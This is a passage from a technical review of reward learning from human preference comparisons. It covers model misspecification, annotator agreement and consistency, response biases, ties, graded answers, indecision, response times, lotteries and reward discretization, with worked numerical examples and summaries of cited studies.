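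Suppose a system has two equally useful goods to give away and can give them to Ann or Ben. Eva mainly wants each of them to get one. If asked who should get the first good, she would choose whoever isn't getting the second. If the question leaves out the second good, her wish for equality gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

Now suppose Ann is Eva's sister, and Eva gives equality a weight of 90% and helping her family a weight of 10%. Her desire for equality cancels out in each comparison, so only the family preference affects her answers. The learner concludes that both goods should go to Ann. This is worth 0.1 by Eva's own weights, while giving one good to each person is worth 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that these answers are compatible with any weight on equality from zero to almost 100%, so more answers to the same kind of question would not help.

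In other cases, the comparisons contain evidence of the value, but a standard learner misinterprets it. Suppose Eva thinks that Ann should get 55% of the goods. Giving both goods to Ben is then slightly worse than giving both to Ann, so when Eva doesn't know where the other good will go, she leans towards Ann in each comparison. The learner can reproduce her choices perfectly by assuming that she always wants Ann to receive the good, and it then gives Ann 100% of the goods.

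These results depend on how people deal with the missing information. Flanigan and Si assume that Eva considers everything the system might do elsewhere and treats all the possibilities alike. A real person might instead assume that Ben will get the other good, and answer "Ann" for the sake of equality. Her answers would then be some evidence that she values equality, but a learner that ignored her assumption would still misinterpret them. The paper doesn't test which of these people do. Either way, the difficulty comes from the question, so asking people directly about such values seems more promising than collecting more comparisons of single cases.

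### How far a small error can distort the reward

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that it does not always do so, by constructing small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

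Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. Suppose the true reward gives accuracy and brevity a weight of 1 each. In half the pairs, one answer is better by 1 unit on both. In the other half, it is better by 1 unit of accuracy and 0.9 units of brevity. The log-odds of picking the better answer should be 2 for the first half and 1.9 for the second, which correspond to rates of 88.1% and 87.0%. If a small bias raises the second rate to 89.1%, the log-odds there become 2.1. The only weights that fit both rates are then 3 for accuracy and −1 for brevity, so an error of about two percentage points reverses the sign of the weight on brevity.

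Hong and colleagues also identify conditions that prevent this. If the logarithm of the assumed choice probabilities is sufficiently curved as a function of the reward's parameters, the error in the reward is bounded linearly by the error in the human model. For the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of features, a bound of this kind is easy to derive. Let ε be the largest difference between people's actual choice rates and those the model predicts from the true weights. Let D be the largest distance between the features of two compared answers, and c the smallest curvature of the average log-likelihood in any direction. At the true weights, the slope of the average log-likelihood is at most εD. Moving towards the best fit changes the slope at a rate of at least c, so the fitted weights are at most

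εD / c

away from the true ones.

In the example, c is nearly zero because accuracy and brevity almost always vary together, so it is hard to tell from the data whether one weight should be higher or the other lower. Curvature also becomes small when people nearly always agree, because even large changes in the value gap then barely change the choice rate. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change ε or c. Developers can raise c by choosing pairs in which the features vary independently and the better answer doesn't win almost every time.

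Results for demonstrations are less encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2024) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the error in the reward to stay below a given limit in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward. One assumption they examine is the rate at which people discount the future. Suppose a person is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward 50 steps later. A learner infers that the later reward is worth 13 if it assumes she discounts by 5% per step, and 194 if it assumes 10%.

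These are worst cases, and a typical bias may do much less damage. In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often good enough. Whether that holds for real annotators depends on how their choices depart from the assumed model and whether the compared pairs vary enough to limit the effect.

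## How reliable human comparisons are

Researchers usually check how reliable annotators' choices are by measuring how often two people pick the same option from a pair, and how often one person picks the same option when shown the pair again.

### Agreement between annotators

Even experts who take their time agree on only about seven comparisons in ten. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation. They spent over an hour per comparison on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. Crowd workers and researchers agreed 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, an older dataset of chatbot answers.

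Two people who guess will also agree on half of all pairs. Researchers therefore often correct for chance by reporting κ (kappa):

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the research reports κ was 0.43, ranging from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law.

Correcting for chance agreement matters when the tasks differ. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five annotators judge AI-generated videos singly and in pairs. The annotators agreed 77% of the time when they passed or failed single videos, but only 55% when they compared pairs. Lian and colleagues conclude that single judgments are more consistent, because people comparing videos have to break near-ties arbitrarily. But the published κ values, 0.49 and 0.35, imply that chance agreement was about 55% for single videos and 30% for pairs, so the pairwise task must have allowed more than two answers.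 After correcting for chance, single judgments are still more consistent, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw figures.

### What an agreement rate can show

Two people could agree on 75% of pairs because all pairs are equally hard and each person picks the better answer about 85% of the time. Both are then right on 72% of pairs and both wrong on 2%, so they agree on about 75%. They would also agree on 75% if half the pairs had an obvious answer and each person chose at random on the rest, because they would agree on all of the first half and on half of the second.

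A reward model should learn different things in the two cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first case implies a reward gap of about 1.7 for every pair, while the second implies no gap for half the pairs and a very large gap for the rest.

We can tell the cases apart with more labels per pair, but three are not enough. When three people choose between two options and don't all agree, exactly one of the three pairings of people agrees. The share of unanimous pairs can therefore be calculated from the agreement rate, whatever the mix of easy and hard pairs. The experts on research reports were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, close to the 57% that their agreement rate implies, so this figure adds almost no information.

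| Labels per pair | Unanimous if all pairs are equally hard | Unanimous if half are obvious and half are coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 45% | 53% |
| 10 | 21% | 50% |

Real datasets often contain both easy and hard items. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German-speaking crowd workers labelled TikTok content for hate speech. Pairs of workers agreed 56% to 69% of the time on contested topics and over 90% on clear-cut ones. An expert who relabelled 120 items matched the crowd's majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. These labels were for single items, but comparisons probably vary in difficulty too.

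Developers sometimes treat the agreement rate as a ceiling on how well a reward model can predict people's choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* describes 71.4% as a practical upper bound, and its own model reaches 65.7%. The bound holds if experts always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. But if each expert instead has an 83% chance of picking the better report in every pair, two experts still agree about 71% of the time, while a model that always picks the better report matches 83% of their answers. The 65.7% model could therefore be about 17 percentage points below the best possible result, rather than about 6.

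High agreement also doesn't show that people are right, because they may all miss the same hidden error.

### The same person twice

There is much less evidence on how often people agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about them, and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

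A person who picks one answer with a probability of 80% each time will repeat her choice 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. These people may have been somewhat more consistent than that, since they could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer the second time counted as a change. Because the sample is small, the margin of error on the 68% is at least 11 points either way, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. Still, that difference fits the idea that people are less consistent when the value gap is small. The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which made the labels more reliable but left out the hardest pairs.

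### Experts and crowd workers

Experts usually agree with one another more than crowd workers do. The largest difference here is in literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared human-written passages with AI-generated ones. Agreement on writing quality (κ) was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. On faithfulness to an author's style, it was 0.58 among the trained readers and 0.10 among the general readers.

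When the AI systems were only prompted to imitate an author, trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while general readers slightly preferred the AI writing on quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar result, but in that study the gap between the groups on quality shrank from 39 percentage points to 7 after the AI systems were fine-tuned on an author's books. One explanation is that fine-tuning removed the clichés and awkward phrases that only experts had noticed.

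General readers' choices can be informative even when κ is low. If every reader has a 60% chance of picking the same passage, two readers agree only 52% of the time, but 500 readers are enough to establish the preference. Low agreement can also come from different tastes. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) explains conflicting verdicts on AI-written stories by grouping readers by what they value. One group, mostly lay readers, cares about accessible and linguistically rich text. Experts may agree more because they learned the same standards, but those may not be the right standards for a system meant to please general readers.

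### Length, order and wording

*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public website for comparing language models, warns that visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully, and that an answer's length, confident tone, emojis and opening words can sway them.

The effect of length is hard to measure because longer answers are often better. In the preference data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. These similar averages could hide a stronger effect, for example if people like detail but dislike padding.

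*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how badly quality and length can be confounded. Annotators picked the output designed to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, but that output was also longer in 99.3% of them. The researchers then rewrote the weaker outputs to be longer than the better ones and asked returning annotators to judge their pairs again. They caution that even this test doesn't isolate a bias towards length, because the added text may contain useful analysis.

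Order effects are easier to deal with. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Suppose annotators have an equally strong lean towards one side when comparing two answers whose value gap gives log-odds of 1. They would pick the better answer 92% of the time when it is on the favoured side and 40% of the time when it is on the other. If developers randomise the sides, the average is 66%, compared with 73% without the lean. Annotators would still pick the better answer more often than not, but the reward model would learn a gap of about 0.7 instead of 1. Developers can't randomise length in the same way, because it is part of the answer itself.

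### Preferences constructed on the spot

The effects of order and wording raise the possibility that some people have no preference until they are asked. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many had no real opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference is slightly different, because the person weighs real considerations, but which ones she weighs depends on what comes to mind.

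Wu tested whether people notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained why. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. Some praised the swapped answer for details that their original choice lacked.

Wu takes this as evidence that asking shapes the preferences used in training. But the swap came after the choice, and people saw only one answer when they explained their choice. The result shows that they often fail to recognise which answer they picked, but not that they would choose differently if they saw both again. The same people agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, which is a more direct sign of unreliable labels.

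Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu had to reverse 16% of the labels to halve the average reward gap for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. This is expected, because random reversals shrink the majority without changing which answer it prefers. If people pick the better answer 85% of the time, reversing 16% of their answers lowers that to 74% and the learned reward gap from 1.7 to about 1.0. A reward model can therefore have good accuracy even when the scale of its rewards is badly wrong.

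Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that many of the human judgements used to train language models don't reflect genuine preferences. They analysed PRISM, in which people rate chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful prompts are. Both use scales of about 100 points. The researchers looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

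They examined 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had rated the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences and 9% as measurement artifacts, such as a high rating for an answer that only repeated the question. The remaining case seemed to be a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the non-attitudes, a person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

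PluriHarms examines seven pairs of prompts and judges that in three of them the prompts differ only in wording. One of these three pairs consists of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated one request 100 and the other 0. Across the three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

### Whether the cut-offs carry the conclusion

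The 15-point cut-off is too low to separate unstable preferences from ordinary noise. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. If these shifts are normally distributed around zero, 32% will be larger than one standard deviation, which is close to the rate in PluriHarms. In a larger pool of less similar prompts, raising the cut-off from one standard deviation to two reduced the rate from 46% to 21% in PRISM and from 31% to 15% in PluriHarms. The researchers say their results also hold with cut-offs of 10 or 20 points, but give no figures.

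A bigger problem is that only 65 of the 136 inconsistencies in PRISM involved ratings of the same answer. In the other 71, people rated different answers differently, as they were supposed to. An appendix also gives the inconsistency rate in PRISM as 55% instead of 20%, with the same cut-offs for score and similarity, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

PluriHarms has a similar problem. In four of the seven pairs, the researchers themselves thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were cases in which somebody rated the more harmful prompt higher by more than 15 points, as they thought she should. (The main text defines consistency for these pairs differently.)

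The evidence from prompts that differ only in wording is stronger. Of these ratings, 29% were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 points apart. But this evidence comes from only three pairs of prompts, and nobody rated the identical prompt twice, so we don't know how much of the difference is due to the wording. The two reactor requests are also arguably not quite equivalent.

We can't infer from the shares of non-attitudes and constructed preferences how common either is among all labels, because the researchers selected only cases that were already inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular. They counted a case as a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't imagine a stable preference about the content, so all 18 cases of small talk went into that category. Someone who doesn't care how a chatbot answers "Hello" may put the slider anywhere. In a pairwise comparison,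 she would pick at random between two replies, and the Bradley–Terry model would correctly learn that they are about equally good to her.

Ghafouri and colleagues base their claim about consequences on how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, relative to random sets of prompts. This measure doesn't use the cut-offs. People with below-median variation rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators are too permissive, and that removing them reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

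But this measure can penalise good discrimination. An annotator who rates a mild prompt about animal cruelty 20 and a graphic one 95 varies more than one who rates both 95, but may be judging more carefully. The appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when only the less variable half of annotators voted, and 11 when only the more variable half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and the 18.6% seems to add the two counts. Some verdicts would also change if a random half of the annotators voted, since each simulated vote had only five voters.

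Ghafouri and colleagues therefore make a good case that some ratings are unstable, but a much weaker one about how many are unstable or how these affect a reward model. They also say little directly about comparisons. A person may use a 100-point scale differently on two days and still pick the same answer from a pair. They accept that many comparisons with clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences, and that we don't yet know whether filtering annotators improves reward models.

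### Carelessness, difficulty and disagreement

Annotators may disagree because some are careless, because the comparison is difficult, or because they want different things. Developers can replace careless annotators or give their labels less weight, and they can offer more time or help with difficult pairs. When annotators want different things, neither remedy will produce a single correct label.

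People labelling the same dataset can disagree for several reasons. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers labelled ten texts on which language models mostly agreed and ten on which they mostly disagreed. Two crowd workers were 14 percentage points more likely to disagree on the second group, which suggests that those texts were harder to label. But on both easier and harder tasks, crowd workers agreed less with other human coders than those coders did with one another. This could be due to carelessness or a lack of training.

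The most useful step is to have several people judge the same pairs twice. When 60% of answers favour x, two people agree 52% of the time, whether each person chooses x with probability 60% or 60% of people always choose x. Asking twice distinguishes these cases, because people repeat their own answers only 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

Let p be a person's probability of picking x, and m the average of p across people. The person repeats their answer with probability 1 − 2p + 2p², while two different people agree with probability 1 − 2m + 2m². Average self-agreement exceeds agreement between people by twice the variance of p, so the gap measures how much people differ in a stable way.

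People may consistently judge the same pairs differently even if they share the same values. One person may be careful and another careless, or one may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. To find out why people disagree, researchers could add pairs with an obvious answer, ask people how they understood the question, and give some of them more time or an expert's notes.

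| Cause | Same person, same pair again | Pairs with an obvious answer | With more time or expert notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often changes her answer | Makes mistakes here too | Improves only if she uses them |
| Answers close in value | Often changes her answer | Few mistakes | People stay split |
| Hidden difference in value | Often changes her answer, or repeats the same mistake | Few mistakes | People converge on one answer |
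| Different values | Rarely changes her answer | Few mistakes | People still disagree |

The second round should come days later, so that people are less likely to remember their first answers. Swapping the sides for a random half of the repeated pairs would show how much order matters, and rewording the question for another random half would show how much wording matters.

Ordinary preference data contain almost no repeated judgments of the same comparison. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that, for pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes in Chatbot Arena, over 99.9% of the combinations of prompt and model pair had only one vote.

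Asking people to repeat a small sample of their judgments is fairly cheap. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of what people want household robots to do, every participant judged the same 20 of 1,800 scenarios a second time. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project, and recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. That many repeats is enough to catch somebody who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary annotators by consistency. If a person repeats her answer on 15 of 20 pairs, her true rate of repeating answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

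## Asking for more than a forced choice

Asking people the same question twice shows how consistent their choices are, but not why they vary. If annotators pick the better answer 62% of the time, the two answers may be close in value, with a gap of 0.5 and a sensitivity β of 1, or the difference may be larger but harder to see, with a gap of 2 and a β of 0.25. Forced choices can't distinguish these cases, so developers have to record something else, such as ties, hesitation or choices between lotteries. Each of these helps only if developers make an assumption about what produces it.

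### Ties

In a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a person reports a preference only if the difference between her two noisy impressions exceeds a threshold δ. If the noise is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, with β set to 1, then

P(she prefers x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y) − δ))),

P(she prefers y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(y) − u(x) − δ))),

and the remaining probability goes to ties. With a threshold of zero this is the Bradley–Terry model, and without noise it is a semiorder.

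Davidson proposed a different formula in 1970. The answers "x", "y" and "tie" occur in the proportions

e^(u(x)) : e^(u(y)) : ν e^((u(x) + u(y))/2),

where ν determines how common ties are. With δ = 1 and ν = 1.72, both models predict 46% ties when the gap is zero. At a gap of 3, Rao and Kupper's model predicts 10% and Davidson's 27%.

What developers should do with ties depends on the model. Under Davidson's model, they can drop ties because the odds between the two decisive answers still equal e^gap. Under Rao and Kupper's, dropping ties exaggerates the gaps. With δ = 1 and a true gap of 1, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the decisive answers gives a gap of 1.43. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option, as Christiano and colleagues did, shrinks the gap to 0.80 under Rao and Kupper's model and 0.54 under Davidson's.

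Ties can also separate the close pair from the hidden one, if the threshold is a fixed amount of value. With sensitivity β, the log-odds of "x" against the other two answers are then β(gap − δ), and those of "y" are −β(gap + δ). Half the difference between these numbers is β × gap, and half their sum, with the sign changed, is β × δ. Dividing the first by the second gives the gap in units of the threshold. With δ = 1, the two pairs produce very different answers:

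| Pair | Better answer preferred | Tie | Worse answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close (gap 0.5, β = 1) | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Hidden (gap 2, β = 0.25) | 56% | 12% | 32% |

This depends on people being as willing to pick a side when they see the difference poorly as when they see it well. Someone who knows a comparison is hard for her may wait for a larger apparent difference before choosing. If her threshold grows in proportion to 1/β, she will give exactly the same answers for the hidden pair as for the close one. An annotator who overlooks the only difference between two answers will also call them a tie, however much the difference matters. People call ties for other reasons too. In the Arena votes that Tang and colleagues analysed, very easy prompts produced more ties.

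Luce's threshold can also be fitted without noise. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar options tend to have similar utilities. It then keeps only the functions that agree with every answer, given a threshold of δ.

In the paper's example, a simulated resident called Alice compares 19 pairs of home temperatures between 10 and 25°C. She states a preference in 17 and notices no difference in the other two. The remaining utility functions differ on whether she would notice the difference between 13 and 18°C. After 40 pairs, the functions that remain indicate that she very probably would not, and that she almost certainly prefers 20°C to 18°C.

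The answers alone reveal little about how utility varies within one threshold, so the method relies on the assumption of smoothness to estimate it. A single mistaken answer can also leave no function that agrees with all the answers. For people who must choose even when they can't tell the options apart, Benavoli and Azzimonti switch to Thurstone's normal curve, which allows for mistakes but uses the same noise level for all pairs.

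### Graded answers

Many datasets record whether one answer is slightly or much better than another. Developers have mostly used these grades through rules of thumb, several of which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. The developers of Llama 2 tried subtracting a margin, ranging from 3 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better", from the reward gap so that training would push strongly preferred answers further ahead. Others counted strong preferences up to three times as heavily as weak ones. The developers did not derive these margins and weights from a model of how people grade.

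Afsharrad and colleagues use ordered logistic regression instead. The annotator's impression of the difference is the reward gap plus noise, and cut-points divide the possible impressions into grades. Training estimates the cut-points along with the rewards. Suppose impressions between −0.5 and 0.5 count as "about equal", and those beyond 2 in either direction as "much better" or "much worse". For a reward gap of 1, the model then predicts:

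| Much better | Slightly better | About equal | Slightly worse | Much worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 35% | 20% | 13% | 5% |

With only three grades and symmetric cut-points, this is Rao and Kupper's model. If the rewards put every training example in the right interval, scaling up all the rewards and cut-points together fits the data even better, so training needs a penalty that keeps them from growing without limit.

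On benchmarks, the method did about as well as the rules of thumb or better. On new comparisons, its predicted grade was within one level of the annotator's about 85% of the time. This is a lenient standard, because with five grades, always predicting "about equal" would miss only the two extremes.

Grades can distinguish the close pair from the hidden one if several people judge each pair and share the same cut-points. If the cut-points above are fixed amounts of value, 26% of answers on the close pair would be "much better" or "much worse", compared with 77% on the hidden pair, where impressions scatter widely. But Afsharrad and colleagues' model has only one noise level, so this scatter would not show up in it as low sensitivity. Most training pairs also have only one label.

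People also mean different things by the same words. One annotator may say "much better" where another would say "slightly better", and if the model uses the same cut-points for both, it will treat this difference in wording as a difference in reward. Separate cut-points for each annotator would fix this, but estimating them takes many answers from each person.

### Reports of indecision

Some people can see every relevant difference and still not know what to choose. Flanigan and Si also examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three comparisons about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen hesitated, corrected themselves or showed some other sign of indecision at least once, and eight did so on at least two comparisons.

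Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, when nothing important is at stake, from conflict, when strong considerations point in opposite directions. Like Shubatt and Yang, they weight the difference on each feature by the feature's importance. A person is indifferent if the sum of the absolute values of these weighted differences is below one threshold. She is conflicted if the sum is above that threshold but Shubatt and Yang's ratio of the net difference to the sum is below a second one.

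A report of conflict can give a learner more information than a forced choice. Suppose only two features matter, their weights add up to 1, and each option is better by 0.5 on one of them. If the second threshold is 0.4 and there is no noise, "I can't decide" means that both weights lie between 0.3 and 0.7, whereas a forced choice would show only which weight is larger.

In their simulations, each decision was between five candidates with five features, and the learner had to find the weights. The first test forced people with thresholds of 0.25 to choose. If undecided people flipped a coin, the learned rule lost on average 0.5% of the range between the best and worst candidates. If they favoured whoever resembled them, it lost 2.6%. The worst-case losses were 21% and 39% of the largest possible range, respectively.

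They then compared learners that could use reports of indecision with learners that could not. The table shows the average loss after 25 questions.

| Learner | Both thresholds 0.4 | Both thresholds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses reports of indecision | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Receives forced choices | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Drops questions that leave people undecided | 1.8% | 5.4% |

Asking people whether they were indifferent or conflicted made almost no difference compared with offering a single "undecided" option. Learning rewards was nearly as fast when the thresholds also had to be learned from the answers as when they were known in advance. Forced choices worked better only at the most extreme thresholds, where people were undecided about almost everything.

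The forced choices in this comparison followed the Bradley–Terry model with β = 10. Since the weights add up to 1 and the features range from 0 to 1, the value gap between two candidates is at most 1, and a gap of 0.1 gives the better candidate a 73% chance of being chosen. Every learner in the table except the one that dropped questions had the correct model of the answers, and an algorithm chose the most informative questions for each learner. A version that had to learn the shape of the noise did equally well with reports of indecision, but worse without them. The benefit could be smaller with randomly chosen questions.

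No people took part in these simulations, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real annotators may save effort by overusing the option. A learner that treated those answers as sincere would infer that the considerations were evenly balanced, when the person had not weighed them.

### Asking which pair is easier

*Comparing Comparisons*, a workshop paper on reinforcement learning, proposes showing a person two pairs at once. She says which pair is easier to compare, then gives her preference for that pair only. She avoids the harder judgment, and her choice of pair shows which preference is stronger. With enough such answers, the learner can order the gaps in value between options, which constrains the utilities much more than ordering the options does. For example, if the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, B's utility must be closer to C's than to A's. The authors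 report promising results on benchmark tasks, with faster learning from less data.

The method assumes the easier pair has the larger gap, which can be false when discriminability varies. Suppose two short answers have a gap of 1 and a β of 2, while two long ones have a gap of 2 and a β of 0.5. People pick the better short answer 88% of the time and the better long answer only 73% of the time. They will correctly say the short pair is easier, and the learner will wrongly infer that its gap is larger. Asking which pair is easier works best when both pairs are of the same kind. It also steers labels away from hard pairs, including those where an important difference is hidden.

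### Response times

People usually answer faster when the difference between the options is large. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* uses the experiment with tilted bars to measure how much response times can tell us about the size of that difference. The experimenter set the true differences, so Xing could compare them with both the choices and the response times. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

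A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, hundreds of times more than the choice. Even if no two response times repeated the same information, it would still take about 29 of them to collect one bit, enough to tell whether a gap is in the larger or smaller half.

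Xing also found that when people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, nearly as large an increase as for one step in the true gap. But people may look longer at a bar they have already begun to choose, so this doesn't show that looking changes the choice.

Xing argues that response times can separate a near-tie from a large gap that people fail to resolve. The data don't test this directly, because that would require pairs with equal choice rates but different gaps. A standard model of such decisions, the drift-diffusion model, suggests when it could work. In this model, noisy evidence accumulates over time, drifting at an average rate v towards the better option, until it reaches a boundary at distance a in favour of one option. With a suitable unit for the noise,

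log-odds of choosing correctly = 2av,

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av).

A pair with a = 1 and v = 0.25 and another with a = 0.5 and v = 0.5 both have log-odds of 0.5, so people choose correctly 62% of the time in each. But they take 0.98 seconds to choose in the first pair and 0.24 seconds in the second. We can therefore tell from choices and times together that the evidence was twice as strong in the second pair and the person was less cautious.

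So response times help when people discriminate poorly because they hurry, but not when the difference is hard to see, because a large gap that is hard to see has the same low v as a small gap that is easy to see.

Times also depend on how fast a person reads and how long the texts are. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, deal with this by comparing times only within groups, such as the answers of one annotator. Their method has three steps:

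1. Sort the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, and treat faster answers as stronger preferences.
2. Add an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero at the end of the list.
3. Train the reward model to make this order probable. At each place in the list, the chance that a comparison comes next is proportional to e raised to the reward gap between its chosen and rejected answers.

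If two comparisons have gaps of 2 and 1, the model assigns a probability of 49% to the correct order and 22% to the order with those two swapped. The imaginary comparison keeps the gaps positive, since it would be likely to come before a real comparison with a negative gap. For a group with only one comparison, the model gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can mix in data without response times.

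In simulations, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data, depending on how the researchers generated the choices and response times. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so the advantage came from the information in them. But the researchers simulated people who answer faster when the gap is larger, so the simulations could not show whether real annotators do. The language-model tests used agreement between annotators to indicate preference strength, and the tests on control tasks used simulated scores.

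The method assumes that, within a group, faster answers indicate stronger preferences. Grouping by annotator and text length makes this more plausible. But an annotator who overlooks a serious error may answer faster than one who stops to check it, and the method then treats the careless choice as the stronger preference.

### Lotteries

Lotteries measure the strength of a preference without relying on how finely people discriminate. Suppose the drinker for whom tea is worth 1, coffee 0.7 and water 0 chooses between coffee for certain and a lottery that gives her tea with probability p and water otherwise. If her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of taking the lottery are β(p − 0.7), where β is her sensitivity to differences in utility. When p is 0.8, she takes the lottery 88% of the time if β is 20 and 62% if β is 5. A lower β makes her switch from coffee to the lottery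 more gradual as p rises, but she still takes the lottery half the time when p is 0.7.

But discriminability affects the result if she also has a default, such as a liking for certainty. A default of 0.5 towards the coffee moves the midpoint to 0.7 + 0.5/β, so coffee appears to be worth 0.725 if β is 20 and 0.8 if β is 5.

In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) estimate a utility function for money from many choices between lotteries. They fix the utilities of the worst and best outcomes at 0 and 1, which sets the unit, so they can estimate the amount of noise along with the other utilities. They assume that utility rises with money at a decreasing rate, but they don't assume a particular formula. They tested the method on a simulated investor.

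Choices between lotteries are themselves noisy. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people give the same answer to a repeated question about risk 75% to 85% of the time. If all questions were equally hard, 80% consistency would mean that people made their more common choice 89% of the time. The method also assumes the same amount of noise for every pair of lotteries, but Shubatt and Yang found that some pairs are much harder to compare than others.

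A more basic problem is that people may not maximise expected utility. If they exaggerate small probabilities, for example, the estimated utilities will reflect that exaggeration as well as how much they value the outcomes. Annotators would also find it hard to say how good a 70% chance of one chatbot answer and a 30% chance of another would be. Nor can a lottery reveal the importance of an error that annotators have missed.

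### Rewards that distinguish equally good answers

Reward models can also make the opposite mistake and give different scores to answers that people consider equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. One reward model scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, at −18.8. Training on these scores teaches a language model to prefer some correct answers to others, and even a wrong answer to a correct one.

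To address this, they sort the answers to each prompt into groups and give every answer in a group the same whole-number reward. They run the reward model on each answer several times, randomly switching off a few of the model's units each time, and measure uncertainty by how much the scores vary. Two answers can share a group only if their scores are likely enough to be within Δ of each other.

They tested this on a benchmark where many prompts have several correct answers. They counted two scores as equal if they differed by at most 10% of the spread for that prompt. The table shows how often each reward model scored correct answers above wrong ones, and how often it gave equally good answers equal scores.

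| Reward model | Correct above wrong, original | Correct above wrong, grouped | Equal scores, original | Equal scores, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

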